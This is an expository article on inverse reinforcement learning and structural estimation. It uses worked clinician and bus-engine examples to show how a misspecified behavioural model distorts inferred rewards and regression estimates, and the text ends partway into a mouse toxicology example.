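# Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour when the model of behaviour is wrong

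## What must be assumed to read a reward from behaviour?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what an agent values from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The analyst represents the agent's values as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and looks for the reward function that best accounts for the record. Economists call this structural estimation. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour.

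Analysts often want one number from the inference. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) modelled a doctor's reward as a weighted sum of two predicted outcomes, tumour volume and side effects. A doctor treats aggressively if the weight on tumour volume is larger and cautiously if the weight on side effects is larger. Hospitals or regulators could use such weights to compare practice between institutions.

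Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how values turn into actions. A doctor who often withholds treatment may care a great deal about side effects, or she may care little about them and make many mistakes. Her records can be identical in both cases, so the analyst can infer her aims from them only by assuming something about how well she pursues those aims.

### Rewards, policies and values

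The standard setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), whose parts are easiest to see in a real case. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when each bus should get a rebuilt engine. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses.

- The *state* $s$ is whatever about the situation matters to the decision. For Zurcher it is the mileage since the last engine replacement.
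- The *action* $a$ is what the agent picks, here to replace the engine or keep it.
- The *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the chance of each next state. If Zurcher keeps an engine at 150,000 miles, next month's reading will probably be a few thousand miles higher. If he replaces it, the count restarts.
- The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives the payoff in the current period. For Zurcher it is minus the month's running costs, or minus the cost of a replacement, about 8,000 dollars on average.
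- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a payoff for each period of delay. At 0.99 a month, a bill of 100 dollars due in a year weighs about 89 dollars today.
- A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "replace with probability 0.01 at 100,000 miles and 0.10 at 250,000". The policy that the agent in fact follows is its *behavioural policy*.
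- The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \mid s_0 = s\right]$. A bus at 20,000 miles has a higher value than the same bus at 300,000, because the expensive months are further off.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. One more quantity does most of the work later on, the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible ever after:

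$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

This is a form of the Bellman equation. The agent's best action in state $s$ is the one with the highest $Q^*$.

Running costs in Rust's model include the goodwill that the company loses when a bus breaks down full of passengers. Rust had no data on that loss, so he had to infer it from what Zurcher did. A replacement engine for the newer buses cost about a quarter more than one for the 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles and 14.6 months earlier on average. Rust concluded, without having measured them, that the running costs of the newer buses presumably rise faster with mileage. This conclusion assumes that Zurcher weighs costs correctly and doesn't simply fuss more over new buses. Rust trusted him because he had worked in bus maintenance for over 20 years, which gave him plenty of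 time to learn, and because he presumably wished to keep his job. Those reasons are decent, and people rarely have any as good for trusting the agents whose rewards they now try to infer.

### Three rules that turn a reward into behaviour

A *behavioural model* is the analyst's assumed rule for getting from a reward function to a policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists three behavioural models as the most common in IRL.

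*Optimality* is the simplest. The agent takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

An optimal agent always takes the same action in a given state, unless actions tie. Real records show more variation. Among the 1975 buses, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 121,300 to 387,300. If mileage is the only state and running costs rise with it, an optimal manager has a single replacement threshold, and the model gives zero probability to any replacement on the wrong side of it. Only a reward that leaves Zurcher indifferent across the whole range would fit these records, and such a reward is useless to the analyst.

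*Boltzmann rationality* allows for noise. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher value. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches optimality. Between two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$, the agent picks the better one at odds of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1 and about 20 to 1 for a gap of 3. Larger mistakes are therefore rarer than smaller ones, and the formula fixes how much rarer. Statisticians call this kind of formula *softmax* or *logit*.

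There is something odd about the Boltzmann agent when decisions come in sequence. $Q^*$ is the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, so the agent slips today while reckoning its future as though it will never slip again. *Maximum causal entropy* removes the inconsistency. Here the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)\right], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

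$H$ is the entropy of the choice. For two actions it is 0.69 when the agent tosses a coin, 0.33 when it picks one of them nine times in ten, and 0 when it always picks the same one. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. The policy that solves this problem is again a softmax,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha}},$$

where $Q_{\text{soft}}$ solves the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by its smooth counterpart, $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha}$. The agent's own future noise is now part of its calculation.

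In a one-step decision, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are the same model, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Over several steps, they can predict different behaviour. Suppose that going left leads to one option worth 1 and going right leads to a choice between two options, each also worth 1, with no discounting. A Boltzmann agent values both directions equally and goes each way half the time. An agent with the entropy bonus and $\alpha = 1$ goes right two times in three, because it values having two options there, and takes each of the three paths equally often. An analyst who sees an agent go right two times in three will therefore infer a preference for the right-hand branch if they assume Boltzmann rationality, but no preference if they assume maximum causal entropy.

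Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent who maximised the entropy of whole trajectories would also get a bonus for randomness in the environment, and so would drift towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. They add that the maximum causal entropy model appealed to people who work with human data because it gives any set of demonstrations a nonzero probability, even when no reward function of interest would make every step optimal.

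### Two routes to the same formula

Economists and computer scientists separately reached nearly the same softmax model. The economists' work, called *dynamic discrete choice*, runs from Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to Rust's model of bus engine replacement. In Rust's model, each action in each state carries an extra payoff, called a shock, that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. A shock might reflect a knocking noise that was never recorded in the maintenance log. The agent never errs and always picks the action with the highest total, including the shock. If the shocks are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, an analyst who sees only the mileage will observe choices with exactly the softmax probabilities. In a footnote, Rust described his paper as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to start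 from the objective and derive the best replacement rule.

In machine learning the usual starting points are a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), though Rudolf Kalman had studied an earlier version of the problem for linear systems in 1964. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, so they preferred a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Later work allowed for noise in the behaviour. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used the Boltzmann form in 2007. By 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues had derived the causal entropy version from a different principle, which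 is to choose the most random policy among those that match the agent's average totals on a list of features, such as miles driven or hills climbed. The reward weights are then the multipliers on the matching constraints.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and call Ziebart's model "nearly isomorphic" to dynamic discrete choice with extreme value shocks. Rust founded one of the two literatures, so he is not a neutral surveyor, but the equivalence follows from algebra. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) starts from the same equivalence and treats the two as a single structural model.

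The explanations behind the formula still differ. If Zurcher keeps an engine to 300,000 miles, the economist assumes he knew something good about it, while a user of the Boltzmann model assumes he made a mistake. Taken literally, the entropy model implies that he likes to vary his choices, and Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why anyone would. They mention that entropy could represent the cost of gathering information before a choice, though so far this interpretation covers only one-off decisions. Anyone who means to correct the agent's errors on its behalf needs to know which explanation is true, and records of mileage and replacements are not enough to determine that.

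### The policy model and the behavioural model

An analyst can go wrong in two separate places, and much depends on keeping them apart.

A direct model of the policy is a formula for how the probability of each action depends on the state, such as a logistic regression of treatment on severity. Econometricians call this kind of model *reduced-form*. It includes no reward and doesn't assume that the agent is rational. It is wrong if the true probabilities don't lie on the fitted curve, but with enough data an analyst can detect the mismatch and fit a more flexible curve.

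The behavioural model is the other place. Skalse and Abate treat it as a function $f$ from reward functions to policies. The agent has a true reward $R^*$ and produces the policy $g(R^*)$ by some process $g$ of its own. The analyst assumes $f$ and settles on a reward $R_h$ such that

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the behavioural model is *misspecified*. $R_h$ is then a *model-implied reward*, the reward that would explain the policy if the behavioural model were correct. It may differ from the *structural reward* $R^*$, which drives the agent's choices.

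An analyst who fits an agent's policy exactly can still use the wrong rule to infer a reward from it. With a flexible enough reward function, a softmax model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so an excellent fit doesn't show that the agent is softmax.

Besides the noise, the analyst must specify in $f$ the discount factor, the transition probabilities as the agent understands them and the list of actions open to it, and each can be wrong on its own. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which a mistaken list of options was in some cases catastrophic for the inferred reward. They also cite a finding that human data differ detectably from data simulated under the standard models, so misspecification is a practical concern. Another assumption, usually unstated, is that the person's policy is fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences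 of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to model human error and notes that all of them make this assumption, which is false for someone still learning the task.

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. If the aim is to copy an expert, the reward has to lead to good behaviour but need not match what the expert values. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A planner could in principle achieve a similar gain using weights that do not match what drivers value.

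If the aim is to learn what the agent values, the inferred reward has to be right. It also has to be right for many predictions about what would happen if the world changed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little over time for a reduced-form forecast of what a cut would do. In a study that Rawat and Rust summarise, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used them to compute what would happen under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The welfare finding is only as reliable as the estimated preferences. A model that only copied how Danes behave under the existing tax could not have produced it. Bica and colleagues similarly point out that imitation learning does not reveal the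 trade-offs a doctor makes.

### What unlimited data would settle

An *estimator* is a procedure that turns a sample into a number, and an *estimate* is the number it gives for one sample. If a clinic treats 183 of 200 patients with some condition, the estimator "treated divided by total" gives the estimate 0.915. Many statisticians use *estimand* for the quantity the researcher wants to know. When the model may be wrong, it is more useful to define the estimand as the population quantity the estimator would return with unlimited data, whether or not anyone wanted to know it. In the clinic example, the estimand is the true probability that the clinic treats a patient with the condition.

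As the data grow, an analyst who fits a wrong model by maximum likelihood converges on the *pseudo-true parameter*, the one whose predictions come closest to the truth. The standard error may be tiny even when this parameter is far from the agent's reward, because it measures only how precisely the analyst has estimated the parameter.

*Identification* concerns what unlimited data would establish, and *estimation* concerns how close a finite sample comes to it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces this "infinite observations" view to Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. The simplest example is missing records, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses. If a clinic's computer loses a fifth of its treatment decisions, and doctors treated 90 per cent of patients in the rest, the true treatment rate could be anywhere from 72 per cent, if all the lost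 decisions were refusals, to 92 per cent, if all were treatments. Collecting ten times as much data would not narrow this range, because a fifth of the decisions would still be lost. To narrow it, the analyst needs better records or an assumption about the lost ones. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) adds that authors often conflate identification and estimation. This usually does no harm to the interpretation of empirical results, but it can confuse the assumptions that allow a parameter to be calculated from population data with the conditions for estimating it reliably from a sample. In reward inference, the main assumption behind identification is the behavioural model.

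### A clinician with a constant error rate

A small invented example, simple enough to work through by hand, will help compare methods. A clinician sees patients whose illness has severity $x = 0$, $1$ or $4$. Treating a patient is worth $x - w$ relative to not treating, where $w$ is the weight the clinician puts on side effects. This is a simplified version of the weights in Bica and colleagues' model. The true value of $w$ is 0.5. The decision about one patient has no effect on the next, so there are no transitions or discounting.

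The clinician takes the better action 90 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes.

| Severity $x$ | Gain from treating, $x - 0.5$ | Better action | Probability of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | don't treat | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | treat | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | treat | 0.9 |

Economists call an agent like this a *trembler*. It knows what it wants but sometimes chooses something else by mistake. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines this formally with a tremble probability, which governs the mistakes a utility-maximiser makes at the moment of choice. In reinforcement learning, the same behaviour is called an $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, here with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

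The softmax model is wrong for this clinician. In a one-step decision it gives

$$P(\text{treat} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - w)}},$$

so the error rate has to fall as the stakes rise. Keep $w$ at its true value and choose $\beta$ so that the clinician errs on one in ten patients of severity 1, which means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the better action. At severity 4 the stakes are seven times as large, so the odds must be $9^7$ to 1, and the clinician would leave such a patient untreated about once in 4.8 million cases. The real clinician does so once in ten.

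*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) draws the same contrast between trembles and models in which errors are more likely when the options are close in value, and cites evidence that a simple tremble model fails to explain experimental data. Real doctors probably make somewhat fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, so the constant error rate simplifies their behaviour. It provides a case in which the structural reward is known, the agent is right most of the time, and the usual behavioural model is false. Given enough patients, an analyst who estimates a separate treatment probability for each of the three severities will recover the policy exactly, as 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, but must still decide what those probabilities imply about $w$.

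## What does a regression of actions on circumstances estimate?

Few analysts could estimate a separate treatment probability for every kind of patient. Real patients differ in age, blood pressure and a dozen other respects, and most combinations turn up once or never. So analysts fit a formula instead, and for a yes-or-no action the formula is usually a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{treat}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{treat}\mid x)} = a + bx.$$

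The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of treatment. It is 0 when treatment is as likely as not, about 2.2 when the odds are 9 to 1 in favour, and about −2.2 when they are 9 to 1 against.

So far the regression describes only a policy. To read it as a preference, the analyst assumes that the clinician follows the softmax model and that treating is worth $x - w$ to her. Her log-odds of treating are then $\beta(x-w)$, a straight line with slope $b = \beta$ and intercept $a = -\beta w$. The analyst therefore computes $w = -a/b$, the severity at which the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent, and calls it the clinician's weight on side effects. When the formula includes several circumstances, analysts read the ratios of the coefficients as exchange rates. If a point of severity raises the log-odds by 0.4 and a year of age lowers them by 0.02, the clinician apparently trades one point of severity against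 twenty years of age.

Toxicologists who compare exposed with unexposed mice likewise read the coefficient on exposure as the chemical's effect on behaviour. Even if the policy formula is wrong, the estimate normally has an estimand, though it may not be the one the toxicologist wanted. Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology*, go further and object that a wrong formula may leave the estimate without any true estimand, so they avoid modelling the policy.

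### Where a wrong fit settles

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to a maximum likelihood estimate when the true distribution is outside the model. He credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with independently being the first to ask whether such an estimate converges. It does under regularity conditions, and White called the limit well defined but warned that it may not equal the parameter of interest.

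The derivation is short. Let $p(x)$ be the share of patients with severity $x$, $\pi(a \mid x)$ the clinician's actual policy and $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ the model's version of it, where $\theta$ stands for the coefficients. Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. As records accumulate, that average approaches

$$\sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi(a\mid x) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

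Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, rewrites this kind of expression by adding and subtracting the logarithm of the true probability. For the clinician the result is

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log \pi(a\mid x) \;-\; \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi \log(\pi/\pi_\theta)$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a patient whom the clinician treats with probability 0.9, it is 0.23 if the model puts the probability at 0.60 and 0.57 if the model puts it at 0.39. The first term in the expression does not contain $\theta$, so the estimate converges on

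$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_x p(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This $\theta^*$ is the pseudo-true parameter. If some $\theta$ reproduces the policy exactly, every divergence is zero at that $\theta$ and the shares $p(x)$ don't matter. If none does, the fit must be wrong at some values of $x$, and the shares determine which ones. In that case $\theta^*$ depends partly on the mix of patients the clinician sees, which is separate from both her values and her habits.

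For the logistic regression, setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives two conditions. Write $\pi(x)$ for the true probability of treatment and $q(x)$ for the fitted one:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,[\pi(x) - q(x)] = 0, \qquad \sum_x p(x)\,x\,[\pi(x) - q(x)] = 0.$$

The fitted curve must match the overall treatment rate and the average severity of treated patients, but it need not match the treatment rate at any particular severity. Ziebart's maximum entropy method imposes the same conditions, with severity as the feature.

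The argument depends on there being a single best $\theta$. There may not be one, especially when the person fitting the model also acts on it and so affects which data arrive next. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, simulated a decision-maker who repeatedly chose an action, observed the payoff and updated a model whose payoff curve had the wrong shape. The most probable parameter did not settle on one value. Dai therefore replaces the pseudo-true parameter with a *pseudo-truth set*, and shows that under some conditions the decision-maker's beliefs concentrate on that set.

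### One clinician, five mixes of patients

The clinician who errs one time in ten treats patients of severity 0, 1 and 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which are log-odds of −2.2, 2.2 and 2.2. No straight line passes through all three points, so the regression is misspecified whenever all three severities occur. The table gives the limit of the fit for five mixes of patients. The clinician's policy is the same in every row, and the true $w$ is always 0.5.

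| Share of patients at severity 0 / 1 / 4 | $b$ | $w$ | Fitted probability at severity 0 | at 1 | at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / none | 4.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | no patients |
| a third each | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 5% / 47.5% / 47.5% | 0.35 | −3.17 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| none / 50% / 50% | 0 | undefined | no patients | 0.90 | 0.90 |

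The fitted probabilities in the second row are 0.328, 0.596 and 0.976 to three decimal places. They add up to 1.9, as the true ones do, and the sums weighted by severity are both 4.5. So the fit meets its two conditions, although it is off by 0.3 for patients of severity 1.

In the third row, only one patient in ten has severity 1, so the fit largely sacrifices accuracy for these patients, even though the divergence at severity 1 is about twenty times the divergence at severity 0. It estimates their chance of treatment as 39 per cent, when the true figure is 90 per cent. Since the inferred $w$ is above 1, the analyst would also conclude that the clinician thinks treating them does more harm than good.

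The fourth row is worse, because $w$ is negative, as though the clinician regarded side effects as a benefit, and the fit predicts that she treats three-quarters of the patients whom she actually nearly always leaves untreated.

In the last row the fit is perfect, but $w$ is undefined because the line is flat and never crosses 50 per cent. A real sample would seldom give a slope of exactly zero, which is more dangerous for an analyst who looks only at the ratio, because $w$ would then have a value. If the clinician happened to treat 90 per cent of the patients at severity 1 and 91 per cent at severity 4, $w$ would be −56. If the two percentages were swapped, it would be 61.

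Only the first row has the right answer, and only by coincidence. A clinician who errs at a constant rate responds only to whether treatment is worth it, so she would behave the same way if her true $w$ were 0.2 or 0.9. The regression would still return 0.50, the midpoint between the two severities in the data.

When all three severities are present, $w$ can take any value below 2, depending on the mix of patients. As severity 1 becomes rare, $w$ approaches 2, the midpoint between 0 and 4. As severity 0 becomes rare, $w$ falls without limit.

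The same thing happens in ordinary linear regression. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the population slopes depend on how the regressors are distributed if and only if the true average response is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) generalises this by defining a regression quantity as well specified for a given pattern of responses if it would be the same under every usable distribution of the regressors. By that definition $w$ is badly misspecified here, and we can tell this without knowing anything about the clinician's reward.

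### Comparing two groups

Suppose a regulator compares two clinics. Clinic A sees the three severities equally often, and clinic B has the 45/10/45 mix. The clinicians at both act exactly like the one in the example. The regulator fits a regression at each clinic, gets a $w$ of 0.65 at A and 1.46 at B, and reports that B's staff care more than twice as much about side effects.

Pooling the records does not help. If the regulator takes equal numbers of records from each clinic and fits one regression with a common slope and an extra term for being at clinic B, the coefficient on that term converges to −0.84. The regulator would conclude that a patient at B has less than half the odds of treatment of an equally ill patient at A, although the odds are identical at every severity. With enough records, a test of the hypothesis that the clinics do not differ will almost certainly reject it.

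Buja and colleagues point out that two studies can use the same variables and the same model and still estimate different coefficients, because their subjects cluster in different parts of a curve that the model treats as a line. Meta-analysts call such differences parameter heterogeneity. Buja and colleagues add that differences in one regressor are easy to spot, but with several regressors the effect can become virtually impossible to diagnose from published summary statistics.

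Comparing exposed and unexposed groups raises the same difficulty, and randomising the exposure solves only part of it. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if the exposure then changes which situations the subjects get into, the groups' records come from different states. This is almost unavoidable in sequential problems, because an agent's actions help determine its later states. For example, a bus manager who replaces every engine by 200,000 miles leaves no records of decisions at 300,000. If two managers view costs the same way but one is more forgetful, their records will have different distributions of mileage, and a misspecified regression can make this look like a difference in preferences.

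Reweighting the records removes the false difference between the clinics. The regulator can give each of clinic B's severity-1 patients a weight of 10/3, and each of its other patients a weight of about 0.75, so that B's mix of severities matches A's. Because these weights depend only on severity, they don't change the probability of treatment at each severity, so B's $w$ becomes 0.65, the same as A's. This method requires both clinics to see patients of every severity. Both estimates are still too high, since the true value is 0.5.

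Buja and colleagues also use reweighting as a diagnostic. They re-estimate a coefficient many times, each time giving most weight to observations near a different value of the regressor, and check whether the estimate changes. In data on homelessness in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient on a tract's minority share was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high. An analyst who tried this on the clinician would find a slope of 4.39 between severities 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 4, and would probably stop describing the clinician with a single $w$.

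The diagnostic works only over the range in the data. An analyst with the first mix in the table would see a perfect fit under any weights and have no warning that the fit fails at severity 4. As Buja and colleagues point out, a model is more likely to look correct when the regressors span a narrow range.

### Precise intervals around the wrong number

Statisticians have a standard remedy for misspecification, called *robust* or *sandwich* standard errors. The usual standard error relies on the model to work out how much an estimate would vary between samples. The sandwich version measures that variation from the data. For one parameter and $n$ independent observations, Stanford's notes give the approximate variance as

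$$\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}[z]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[z']\big)^2},$$

where $z$ is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameter, evaluated at the pseudo-true value, and $z'$ is the derivative of $z$. When the model is correct, $\operatorname{Var}[z]$ equals $-\mathbb{E}[z']$ and the expression collapses to the usual formula. With several parameters these quantities become matrices, one sandwiched between two copies of another.

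The notes work through a model in which waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Suppose a mouse's pauses between lever presses average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. An exponential distribution with that mean also has a standard deviation of 10, so the usual standard error for the rate is twice as large as it should be, and the sandwich estimator corrects it. The corrected interval works well for the reciprocal of the average pause. But the correction doesn't change the model's other predictions, such as that about one pause in ten lasts less than a second. A mouse that never pauses for less than four seconds could produce the same mean and standard deviation.

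If the true relationship between states and actions is curved, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even when the agent always acts the same way in the same state, because each sample contains a different mix of states. Sandwich standard errors account for this variation, while the usual formula misses it by treating the states as fixed. In the Los Angeles data, Buja and colleagues found that switching to sandwich errors cut the t-statistic on industrial land use from 2.82 to 1.53, which is below the conventional threshold for significance.

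So in large samples, robust standard errors give a valid interval for the pseudo-true parameter. With 10,000 patients in the 45/10/45 mix, the robust 95 per cent interval for the clinician's $w$ runs from about 1.40 to 1.52, but the true value is more than thirty standard errors away.

Freedman (2006), in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, argues that robust standard errors add little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual ones are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance, but the parameters being estimated are likely to be meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics.

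The objection is hard to avoid when the action is yes-or-no. The probability of treatment then determines the whole distribution of the action, including its variance, so if patients are independent, the usual standard errors can be wrong in a large sample only if the fitted curve is wrong. The objection does not always apply when the action is a quantity, such as a number of lever presses. An analyst can have the right curve for the average number of presses but the wrong model of the variation around it. Robust standard errors then correct a real fault without changing what the coefficients mean.

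King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, suggest a better use for robust standard errors, which is to compare them with the usual ones as a check on the model. If the two differ widely, they argue, it is very optimistic to assume that the misspecification has affected only the standard errors, and the researcher should re-examine the model. But similar standard errors don't show that the model is correct. For the clinician's $w$ in the 45/10/45 mix, the usual standard error is 0.029 and the robust one is 0.030, yet the estimate is nearly three times the true value.

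### Choosing a summary on purpose

A researcher can use a regression line without believing that it is the truth, by declaring in advance that the target is the best-fitting line in a stated population. Statisticians call such a target a *projection parameter*. As the sample grows, the bias in estimating this line disappears, but the gap between the line and the true curve remains. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends treating models in general as best approximations.

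Under this approach, the researcher must name the population, including its mix of states. A health service might care about all future patients, while a hospital auditing its own records might care only about the patients it saw. Even with the same data, these two targets are different estimands and have different correct standard errors. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng study the second kind of target, conditional on the covariates in the sample, and find that in misspecified models its robust variance is generally smaller than White's.

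Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, apply the idea to experiments in which an algorithm chooses a treatment for each person and keeps adjusting its choices. For example, a phone app might decide when to prompt people to exercise. They regress outcomes on circumstances separately for each treatment, and aim for the best linear approximation over everyone who enters the experiment. If the algorithm mostly sends prompts to people who are already active, a regression fitted to those who received a prompt gives the best linear approximation for an unrepresentative group. To correct for this, Guo and Xu weight each record by one over the probability with which the algorithm chose the treatment. They also show that some standard algorithms never settle into a stable way of choosing when the model is wrong, which can invalidate the confidence intervals.

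Their regressions describe what treatments do to people, so the question of preference doesn't come up. For a comparison of behaviour between two groups, the most useful proposal is in Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*. They define the target without assuming that any regression formula is true. Let $\pi_A(x)$ and $\pi_B(x)$ be the probabilities of treatment at the two clinics, and let $e(x)$ be the share of patients of severity $x$ who go to B. Their estimand then reduces to

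$$\frac{\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)\,[1-e(x)]\,\big\{\operatorname{logit}\pi_B(x) - \operatorname{logit}\pi_A(x)\big\}}{\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)\,[1-e(x)]},$$

where logit is the log-odds. This is an average of the gap in log-odds at each severity, with most weight on severities that are common and that both clinics see. If the clinics treat every severity alike, each gap is zero and so is the average, whatever their mixes of patients. Where the ordinary regression gave −0.84, this gives 0, which is correct. When the gaps vary with severity the answer does depend on the mix, but the formula shows exactly how.

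The defenders of projection parameters are right that a misspecified regression can still yield something worth reporting, but the result is a statement about policy. The Vansteelandt and Dukes estimand can show that two clinicians behave differently, on average, towards the same kinds of patients, but not that they want different things.

A second clinician also has a true $w$ of 0.5 but errs one time in five, so she treats the three severities with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. She and her colleague see the same patients, a third at each severity, so patient mix cannot explain any difference in their estimates. Her fitted $w$ is 0.73 and her colleague's is 0.65. Her log-odds of treating are on average 0.27 lower than her colleague's because she makes more mistakes, and for two-thirds of her patients a mistake means withholding treatment. This gap could be misread as a reluctance to treat.

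It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real difference in preferences. Two clinicians who err one time in ten, with true weights of 0.2 and 0.9, behave identically to each other at all three severities. No regression, reweighted or not, will show a difference between them, although one minds side effects more than four times as much as the other. A more flexible curve or an unrestricted softmax reward could not reveal the difference either.

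## Can a tolerance be estimated without specifying the policy?

A formula for the policy can be wrong, and even a correct one does not show what the agent wants. Weisenthal and colleagues try to avoid both problems in experiments on mice. They define a reward without a policy formula, using what the experimenter already knows about how a mouse ought to behave in the experiment. The reward has one unknown parameter, the mouse's *tolerance* for departing from that behaviour. If a chemical changes the tolerance, they count this as an effect of the chemical.

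The paper estimates a number without assuming any distribution for the mouse's actions. But calling that number a tolerance requires a rule connecting reward with behaviour, and the rule the paper gives contradicts itself.

### Mice, levers and a 60-second wait

In a *fixed-interval* experiment, a mouse can press a lever at any time, but a press earns a food pellet only if at least 60 seconds have passed since the last pellet. A session lasts 30 minutes, so a mouse can earn up to 30 pellets. Trained mice tend to pause after a pellet and then press faster as the minute runs out, a pattern called a *scallop*.

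The mice came from a study of air pollution. In *Neonatal exposure to ultrafine iron but not combined iron and sulfur aerosols*, Eckard, Marvin and colleagues (2023) had some newborn mice breathe ultrafine iron particles, with or without sulphur dioxide, and others breathe filtered air. Each exposure group had 12 mice of each sex. In *The protracted neurotoxic consequences in mice of developmental exposures to inhaled iron*, Cory-Slechta, Marvin and colleagues (2025) give the intended concentration as 1 microgram of iron per cubic metre, breathed for four hours a day on eight days in the first two weeks of life. The iron-only mice and their controls took the lever test as adults, between 110 and 142 days old.

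Toxicologists usually analyse such data directly. If $A$ is the number of presses and $S$ is 1 for exposed mice and 0 for controls, the standard model is

$$A \sim N(b_0 + b_1 S,\ \sigma^2),$$

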